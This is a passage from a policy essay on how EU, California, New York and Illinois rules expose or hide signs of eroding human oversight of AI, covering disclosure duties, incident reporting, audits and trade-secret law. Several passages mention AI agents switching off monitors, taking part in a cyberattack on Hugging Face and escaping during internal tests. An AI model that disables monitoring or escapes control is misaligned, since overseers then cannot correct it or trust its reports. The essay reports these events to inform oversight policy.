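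Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a model that, in tests, switched off a monitor in 3 of every 1,000 long tasks. Suppose the company also uses the model to review 40% of its code changes. Someone looking for drift would want to know facts like these.

The test result belongs in the technical documentation, which covers how the company trained and tested the model. The Act requires this documentation for all general-purpose models except some open-source ones. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a standard form that signatories can use for much of it. The company has to send the documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

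Signatories to the Code must also give the AI Office a safety framework and a model report without being asked. The framework explains how the company assesses risks and decides which are acceptable. The company must send an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The model report applies the framework to one model and includes the evaluation results and the company's reasons for going ahead. It is due by the time of release, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. The company may redact the model report only where national security law requires it.

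The model report must also describe how the company has used and expects to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which is unusually relevant to drift. But the Code does not require particular figures, so the company could write that the model "assists with code review" and leave out the 40%. For their most capable models, signatories must generally update the report every six months if the model has changed, which gives officials a chance to ask for the number and see whether it is rising.

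| Document | Who must produce it | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Most providers, under the Act | Full version, on request | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | All providers, under the Act | The published summary | The published summary |
| Safety framework | Code signatories, for systemic-risk models | Unredacted version | A summary, in some cases |
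| Model report | Code signatories, for systemic-risk models | Unredacted version, with a narrow exception | A summary, in some cases |

### What the public summary can leave out

Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company initially decides whether publication is necessary. It does not have to publish a summary of the report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

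When a company publishes, it can remove "sensitive commercial information" and details that would make its safety or security measures less effective. Sensitive commercial information seems to be a wider category than trade secrets, since a company might include a fact merely because it would worry customers. The summary of a model report must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level.

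The company in the example could write that its tests "found low rates of interference with monitoring". The company might use the same sentence if its next model switched off the monitor in 12 of every 1,000 tasks. The AI Office could see that the rate had quadrupled, but public readers could not.

California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new frontier model, whether or not anyone considers it necessary. So the European system gives officials much more information than California's does, but gives the public a weaker guarantee of disclosure. This may make little difference to the public in practice, because the leading companies release most of their models in both places and Europeans can read the Californian documents.

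### Serious incidents

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the incident led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
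| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, which is far more than the short statement California asks for. They must also look for incidents in news reports and research papers, and give users a way to report them.

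California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt and the catastrophic risk was debatable. The Code's definition covers a serious cyberattack even without injuries or catastrophic risk. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the company learned of its agents' role on July 20, the five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25.

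A company that has not signed the Code might have found it easier to argue that it did not have to report a cybersecurity breach, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident covers the other harms in the table but does not mention such breaches.

The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In draft guidance on that rule, the European Commission (2025) distinguished it from the duty to report incidents with general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission holds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage candor. The Commission also holds that evidence of what led up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost, so companies should keep track of it continuously. These views seem useful for both kinds of reporting.

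Those records would be valuable for detecting drift, but the AI Office would not receive them routinely.

### Secrecy and the Commission's powers

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favors companies, because a company can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality, while regulators have to meet an undefined standard of strict necessity.

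The criticism is partly right, because Article 78 limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers. If an official looking for drift asked for two years of routine approval logs, the company could reply that most of them have nothing to do with any known risk. But confidentiality does not give companies a general right to refuse requests. The clause is written on the assumption that authorities will hold trade secrets, and the Commission can fine a company that does not answer a proper request.

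The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, when that information is not enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

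Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. In California, it could owe at most $1 million per violation.

These powers are strong, but they mostly concern models rather than the organizations that build them. An evaluation might show that a model can disable a monitor, but not how often the company's managers approve requests without reading them. The AI Office would have to ask for records of that separately.

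It is also unclear how far the rules apply to models that a company has not released. Zhang Ying, in a commentary for the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Zhang considers this a structural gap, since the agents that escaped in 2026 did so during internal tests. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

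Both positions are reasonable. Under the Code, signatories assess risks during development, but the model report is not due until release. The AI Office might therefore never receive a report on a model that is not released. California and New York have an advantage because their internal-use summaries cover unreleased models.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents some of the providers. The later date may come from Virkkunen's confirmation of the requests, which Zhang dates to August 29.

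Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess risks and report incidents.

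It is not certain that companies had to answer the August requests. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, companies may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. The article on general-purpose models has no such exception and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, so the requests were probably binding despite their title.

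Little is known about the replies. On October 11, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq links that number to the copyright requests, so it is unclear how many companies answered questions about safety. The Commission has not named the companies. Arab48 notes that receiving a request does not mean a company has broken any rule.

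Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the AI Office asked good questions, but they can send it information. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An employee who thought a model report understated the company's reliance on AI agents could tell the officials who hold the full version.

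### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version copies much of California's SB 53, including the four kinds of critical safety incident. If the attack on Hugging Face happened again, New York's officials would face the same argument over whether it counted as a critical safety incident.

New York requires faster reports than California. A developer has 72 hours from when it concludes, or knows enough to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Both states allow 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The "reasonable belief" wording helps with a problem Arnold and Llerena identified, because a company cannot put off the deadline until it finishes a long investigation.

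Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience with confidential files and companies that play down their problems. But the act's reporting rules do not let DIGIT inspect an AI company's records on site, as bank examiners can at a bank.

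DIGIT will also receive summaries of risks from internal use, and New York has fixed two weaknesses in California's version of this rule:

- A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. In California it can choose any reasonable schedule and inform the state.
- The office can forward the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue. California restricts its summaries to staff of the receiving agency who need to know.

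*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending such reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could help states with little expertise of their own. It might also reveal when a company has given two states different accounts of the same problem.

As in California, the public will get safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions. Incident reports and internal-use summaries stay confidential. The office's annual reports on incidents, which must be anonymized and protect trade secrets, begin in January 2028, a year later than California's.

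Officials lost some access during the negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version let the attorney general see each developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final version requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require them to hand it over. DIGIT may therefore start with the same redacted framework as the public.

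New York has nearly finished preparing to implement the RAISE Act. DIGIT has opened an online portal where large developers must register by January 1, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Under current guidance, the internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

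The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and other funding, that will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The center may be one of the more important parts of the arrangement, because in the first section's invented example, doubling a regulator's skill at recognizing signs of drift doubled its overall success.

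### What Illinois will audit

Illinois's law, SB 315, also copies most of California's but adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require such an audit of large AI developers. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies describe how they manage risk to making them show that their methods work.

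The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers, which Illinois defines as California does, to begin the audits on January 1, 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to start.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If the developer has promised in its framework that a person will review every major change to a monitoring system, the auditor can check a sample of changes for approvals. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

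Developers must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They can impose strict security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on the company's premises and restricting notes and copies. These rules protect real secrets, but they could make the audit harder, because an auditor who cannot take notes on this year's logs will struggle to compare them with next year's.

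Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

| Reader | Safety framework | Internal-use risk summary | Audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Unredacted | As needed for the audit | Writes it |
| Illinois officials | Redacted | As submitted, in confidence | Redacted |
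| Public | Redacted | Nothing | Summary and redacted copy |

The act gives officials who ask for the audit report access "with redactions", so they get no more of it than the public does. This is odd, because the act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. Since the state can already keep the full report secret, a company has little reason to hide parts of it from the attorney general.

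Illinois requires incident reports to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency within 72 hours. The maximum penalties match New York's, and failing to get an audit is itself a violation.

### The auditor as a third audience

Auditors are a third audience, alongside regulators and the public. Like regulators, they see confidential records, but they cannot order the company to do anything and owe it a duty of confidence. Their findings help only if they reach someone who can act on them.

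The invented numbers from the first section can show how much this matters. Suppose an auditor receives 90% of the signs of drift and, as a specialist, recognizes 40% of those. The company redacts half of the recognized signs, and 40% of the rest force a response once they are public. The chance that any given sign leads to action is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 7%. If the auditor could instead give the full findings to a regulator that acts on half of them, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%.

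The example favors the regulator by assuming that it acts as often as it did in the first section, which is not a safe assumption after Silicon Valley Bank. The calculation also omits the possibility that a company fixes a problem as soon as an auditor points it out. Even so, a state that pays for none of the audit work could gain a lot by reading the full report.

Like annual bank examinations, annual audits produce findings that go out of date. Auditors also have a mixed record with corporate fraud, exposing only 10% of the cases in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, although they had access to the companies' books.

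### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and must list any conflicts of interest in the report.

These rules prevent the most obvious abuses but leave a familiar conflict of interest, because the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to describe problems gently, even if this year's fee is already safe. Auditors have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one could seriously hurt their business.

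An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the experiment. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the state's regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

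Measuring smoke is much simpler than judging whether humans still direct a company, and the experiment changed several things at once. But the experiment's main changes would be easy to copy. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so it could assign the auditors itself and add their fees to that charge.

Other governments are considering who should be allowed to audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the government license the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Two California measures from the 2025–26 legislative session also deal with the supply of auditors. AB 1405 centers on a state register where AI auditors enroll and people can report auditor misconduct, while SB 813 centers on independent organizations that verify AI safety.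 A register could help expose careless auditors, but auditors would still have an incentive to please their clients.

### Whether auditors can publish bad news

In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material departure from the rules, and the company must publish the audit report even if it is unfavorable. The company makes the redactions, but as in California, it must describe and justify what it removed. It can also bind the auditor to confidentiality.

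The act does not expressly let the auditor object to a redaction publicly or tell the state about it privately. METR had a better arrangement when it assessed Anthropic, since it could disclose that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. An Illinois auditor could ask for the same terms, but the company could then hire a less demanding auditor.

Europe's Code handles this a little better. Signatories generally have to use independent evaluators for systemic-risk models, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They include the evaluators' reports in the model report for the AI Office, but must respect existing confidentiality agreements and let the evaluators control the publication of their own findings. Officials may therefore see a critical report even if the public does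 not, though a restrictive agreement could still keep it from them.

Some companies have promised more access than any of these laws requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could be especially good at noticing drift, because they would be present between annual audits and could see how people actually work with the agents.

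The evaluators might also grow too comfortable with their host companies, or depend on them for future access. Since the pledges are voluntary, a company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators found something embarrassing. A good contract would let the evaluators say publicly that their access had ended and tell a regulator why.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It brings in Meta, which declined to sign the European Code, and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it in court to challenge a company's decision to stop them from publishing a bad finding.

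## Trade-secret claims against publication and against officials' use of reports

A law that requires publication has more force than a voluntary accord, but a company can ask a court to block it. On December 29, 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, a law on training data. The law has little to do with drift, but the case will help decide how much any state can make an AI company publish.

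### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, including systems released as early as 2022. They must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover. They include:

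- who owns the data or where it came from
- roughly how much there is, which companies may give as a range
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned or changed it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which is data that software generates

Companies can redact trade secrets from the frameworks they publish under SB 53, but not from the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI under that law.

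### The arguments about property and speech

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the fullest statement of the company's case, argues that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets and its methods for cleaning them are trade secrets, and that a rule requiring xAI to publish them therefore takes its property.

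A court can find that a government action is a taking either automatically or after weighing several factors. xAI argues that AB 2013 is automatically a taking because publication ends the right to keep others out, which is the essence of a trade secret. Lawfare describes a narrower rule, under which a regulation is automatically a taking only if the property loses all economically beneficial use. Otherwise, a court weighs three factors from a 1978 case about a proposed office tower above New York's Grand Central Terminal: how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and what kind of government action it is. On expectations, xAI points out that it began developing its models in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill.

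The company also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient with commercial speech, such as product information, where a state usually has to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI claims that AB 2013 fails both tests, because consumers care how well a model performs and only competitors could use the details of its training. It also calls the law too vague to follow, since a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages.

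California answered that companies can comply without revealing trade secrets and that the law covers only factual, commercial information, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state, compared the summary to an ingredient label.

The state's first answer seems strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and Sokhansanj found both rather general. xAI had also posted one, a day after it sued, and said the summary revealed no secrets, but the company feared that California would demand more.

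### The rulings so far

On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continued. He had to decide only whether xAI would probably win, so his ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

Bernal found that xAI had the right to sue, since the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But the property claim failed for lack of detail. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the complaint conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that xAI's were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows, which it can usually do in a sealed filing.

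xAI did better on speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI system to use, and he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he had too little evidence to say whether the law went further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He was less impressed by the vagueness claim, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

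xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to how they will rule. Even if xAI loses, it can return to Bernal's court with better evidence.

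A win for California would not necessarily protect a law that made companies publish a measure of drift. Bernal's reasoning depends on the summaries describing a product. The share of decisions that no human reviewed describes how a company operates, so a company could argue for strict scrutiny. The state could reply that customers want to know whether people check the software they buy. A confidential report might avoid much of this argument, since PPC Land notes that Bernal distinguished rules requiring companies to inform the public directly from rules requiring them to report to the government.

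### Pesticides, cigarettes and drug prices

The Supreme Court first treated trade secrets as property under the Fifth Amendment in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety studies, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. Congress changed the secrecy rules twice while Monsanto was submitting data, so Monsanto's Fifth Amendment claim depended on which rules applied when it submitted the data.

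| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Was publication a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would protect data marked as trade secrets | It could be, and the government would then owe compensation |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

A company that submits a secret after learning that officials may disclose it cannot reasonably expect them to keep it confidential. This suggests that a legislature should announce early which AI measures it will publish. For the same reason, AB 2013's retroactive application back to 2022 is one of xAI's better arguments. Sokhansanj agrees that the retroactivity could strengthen a takings claim.

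But notice may not be enough. Monsanto received a license to sell hazardous chemicals in return for its data. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court called that license a special benefit and refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product the same way. AI developers do not need a federal license to sell their models, so a court might decide they got nothing in exchange for their secrets.

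A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. The companies already gave federal officials a list of ingredients, but it did not have to show which brands contained them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston blocked the Massachusetts law, though the majority judges did not agree on all the reasons. xAI quotes the lead opinion's concern that the lists would make it "much easier to reverse engineer" a brand. The lead opinion also held that a state that wants to destroy a valuable secret must show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

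Oregon's drug price law fared better. It requires drug companies to explain large price increases, with figures such as costs and profits, to a state agency that publishes the reports. A company can claim that part of a report is a trade secret, but the agency can still publish it if the public interest requires it. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, challenged the law as a whole instead of waiting for the agency to publish a particular secret. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court and upheld the law against both the speech and the property claims. PhRMA's application to put the ruling on hold was pending in July 2026, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology.

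*Stolfi* clearly helps California on speech, because the Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech although they were not advertisements. It helps less on property. xAI stresses that Oregon's officials consider the public interest case by case before they publish a secret, while AB 2013 has no such step. But AB 2013 requires much less detail than Massachusetts did. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, which reveal less.

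### When someone asks for a company's report

The disputes above concern laws that order publication. Trade secrets also matter after a company has filed a confidential report, because anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Suppose an AI company sends an invented federal agency a quarterly report on how its staff supervise its AI agents, and a journalist asks for a copy. The request would usually go like this:

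1. The company has already marked parts of the report as confidential business information, probably when it filed. The agency may not have checked whether the label was justified.
2. The agency has 20 working days to respond to the journalist, though agencies often take much longer.
3. If the agency thinks it may have to release the marked parts, it notifies the company, as a 1987 executive order requires, and gives it time to object.
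4. The company explains why the material should stay secret.
5. The agency decides. If it rejects the objection, it gives the company its reasons and some days' warning before it releases anything.
6. The losing side can sue. If the journalist sues, the agency has to justify its secrecy to a judge, who considers the matter afresh. If the company sues to block the release, the judge normally reviews the agency's reasoning and the record behind it.

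The company can argue against release before the agency decides, but the journalist usually hasn't seen the material and so can't say much about why it matters. Even a weak objection can delay release by months, which is a serious problem if the report shows a worsening trend.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court addressed when a company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its reports. Chrysler held government contracts, so it had to file reports on its hiring of women and minorities. When outsiders requested the reports for one of its plants, Chrysler tried to stop the release. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. A company therefore can't use FOIA to block a release, but it can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision that violates another law.

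For business information, that other law is usually the federal Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authorization can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The act covers much more than ordinary trade secrets, including a company's operations and confidential statistics. A federal appeals court in Washington has read it to cover at least as much as FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. So if the exemption applies, an agency generally must withhold the material unless another law authorizes its release. The act does not bind state officials, who follow their own states' rules.

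### How courts decide what is confidential

That exemption covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial" information. Courts used to let agencies withhold mandatory company reports only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future.

The appeals court in Washington made an exception for voluntary reports in *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies set up an institute to study safety problems at their plants. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not pass them on. An advocacy group sued for the reports and lost. The court held that voluntarily provided information is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public, whether or not release would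 hurt anyone's business.

The court reasoned that people would stop volunteering information if agencies published it. That is plausible for an AI developer that voluntarily reports a strange incident to officials. But the commission had the power to demand the institute's reports, and the ruling still let the industry keep them from the public by volunteering them before the commission demanded them.

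In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test for mandatory reports too. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store in the country received in food stamp payments. A lower court found that publication might do stores some harm but not substantial harm, and ordered the data released. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information can be confidential without such an assurance.

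This makes secrecy easier to claim. A company that never publishes its oversight figures and files them with an agency that has promised confidentiality would meet the test, even if no competitor could use them. In 2016, Congress gave requesters some help by allowing agencies to withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Judges have disagreed about what this requirement adds for business records.

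A requester can also argue that the information isn't commercial. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled that reports on the race and sex of federal contractors' employees were not commercial information, so the exemption did not cover them. A journalist could make the same argument about figures on human oversight, since they describe who holds authority inside a company. The company could reasonably reply that how it approves software is much closer to what it sells than the makeup of its workforce is.

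### How secrecy limits the regulator

These rules can keep information from the public and also stop officials from using it. In the earlier example, two companies' agents found the same way to disable a monitor. A regulator could issue a warning that left out the monitor's design, but other developers might not realize that it applied to their own systems. European officials have a similar problem under Article 78 of the AI Act.

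The Consumer Product Safety Commission faces especially strict limits on what it can disclose. With some exceptions, it must give a manufacturer 15 days to comment before it publishes information identifying the company's product, and it cannot publish what the company has reported about the product's dangers. In April 2019, the commission and Fisher-Price warned parents that ten babies had died since 2015 in a sleeper called the Rock 'n Play. Three days later, Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, after the commission mistakenly sent it data. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that same week. The commission had been able to issue a warning, but the public learned the full scale of the problem only because someone accidentally broke the secrecy rules.

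Secrecy can also keep a regulator from getting help. Until 2016, the EPA could not share companies' confidential data on chemicals with state officials, even those responsible for protecting people from the same chemicals. An AI regulator would probably need outside help more often, since few of its staff would have worked with the newest systems. It could hire an expert as a contractor or temporary employee and bind them to secrecy. This works when the regulator knows which expert it needs, but less well when officials want twenty researchers with different backgrounds to look at a puzzling set of logs.

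### Whether a measure of drift is a trade secret

A law could require AI companies to report the share of software changes approved without human review. A company that made 50,000 changes in a quarter, 24,000 of them approved by AI agents alone, would report 48%.

To count as a trade secret, the figure must have economic value because others don't know it. A competitor would learn that a company can run this way, and might cut its own human reviews to keep up. But it would not learn from the figure which changes are safe to leave to agents or how to build a monitor that catches their mistakes. The company might also lose customers who dislike the figure, but that is a weaker basis for a claim, because trade-secret law mainly protects information that others could exploit, not facts that embarrass the owner.

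The company would also have to show that it made reasonable efforts to keep the figure secret. xAI lists steps that courts look for, such as confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees can see the data. A company that already publishes a similar figure, as Anthropic does with its automation index, would have trouble showing such efforts. After Bernal's ruling, the company would also need to explain what is distinctive about its own figure instead of describing the industry in general.

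The company's trade-secret claim to the exact figure therefore looks weak, though a court could disagree. It would have a much stronger claim to the rules that decide which changes skip human review, or to a breakdown by project that revealed what it was working on. If the company filed the figure in confidence, an agency might still have to withhold it under *Argus Leader*, because information can be confidential without being a trade secret. A legislature that wants the public to see the figure should require its publication by law rather than rely on journalists to request it.

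It could also require something less precise. The table below shows the invented company over a year, along with a simple average for five companies.

| Quarter | Exact figure | 25-point range | 10-point range | Average of five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 25–50% | 20–30% | 20% |
| Second | 33% | 25–50% | 30–40% | 20% |
| Third | 41% | 25–50% | 40–50% | 21% |
| Fourth | 48% | 25–50% | 40–50% | 21% |

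The exact figure nearly doubles while the wide range stays the same. Anthropic's public statement that its speedup was below a factor of 2 could likewise hide a large increase. The average also barely changes, because the other four companies' figures fell from an average of 18.5% to about 14% over the year. A reader who saw only the range or the average could reasonably conclude that nothing was happening at any of the companies.

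With so few companies, an average also protects secrets less well than it seems to. Each company can subtract its own figure from the total. If three of the others had published theirs, it could work out the remaining company's figure exactly.

The narrower range is a good compromise. It shows the rise by the second quarter, and a company would struggle to explain how a competitor could profit from knowing that its figure was between 30% and 40%. AB 2013 already lets companies report dataset sizes as ranges. A company whose figure was just below a boundary would have some incentive to stay there, perhaps by changing how it counts, so the regulator should still receive the exact number and the counting method.

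### Making companies justify their claims

The simplest remedy is to make companies justify a secrecy claim when they make it. In 2016, Congress required chemical companies to substantiate most claims when they file them, and required the EPA to review all claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. By contrast, road safety officials withhold crash narratives before anyone has checked the claim, and California lets AI companies decide what to redact from their frameworks.

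An AI company could be required to explain how a particular competitor would use each item it wants to hide. Many trade-secret claims over oversight figures would probably fail that test. The main difficulty is staff time, because an agency that cannot keep up with its reviews will end up accepting whatever companies write. Reviewing a random sample and fining companies for baseless claims would help. Since *Argus Leader*, a company no longer has to show harm to competition under FOIA, so for federal agencies the AI law itself would have to set the higher standard, as Congress can do.

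### Releasing information later

Most confidentiality claims under the chemicals law expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Ten years is much too long for AI, where a two-year-old figure may describe a company that has completely changed. This rapid change also makes a short delay before publication easier to defend, since old figures quickly lose their value to competitors.

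Any delay slows detection. With a six-month delay, readers at the end of the invented company's year would have just learned the second quarter's 33%, when the current figure was already 48%. With a one-year delay, they would have seen none of the four figures. A delay of one or two quarters seems reasonable for counts like these, though details of a security flaw should stay secret until someone has fixed it. Delayed release would also let outsiders judge the regulator's response without waiting for a collapse like Silicon Valley Bank's.

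### Controlled access for outsiders

Christopher Morten, a law professor, proposes a middle course in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023). He argues that agencies have been too cautious about sharing the business information they hold. Trade-secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from exploiting a secret, so an agency can often share one with people who will use it for other purposes, such as research or journalism. The agency would choose who gets access and why, and recipients would agree to conditions on using and sharing the information.

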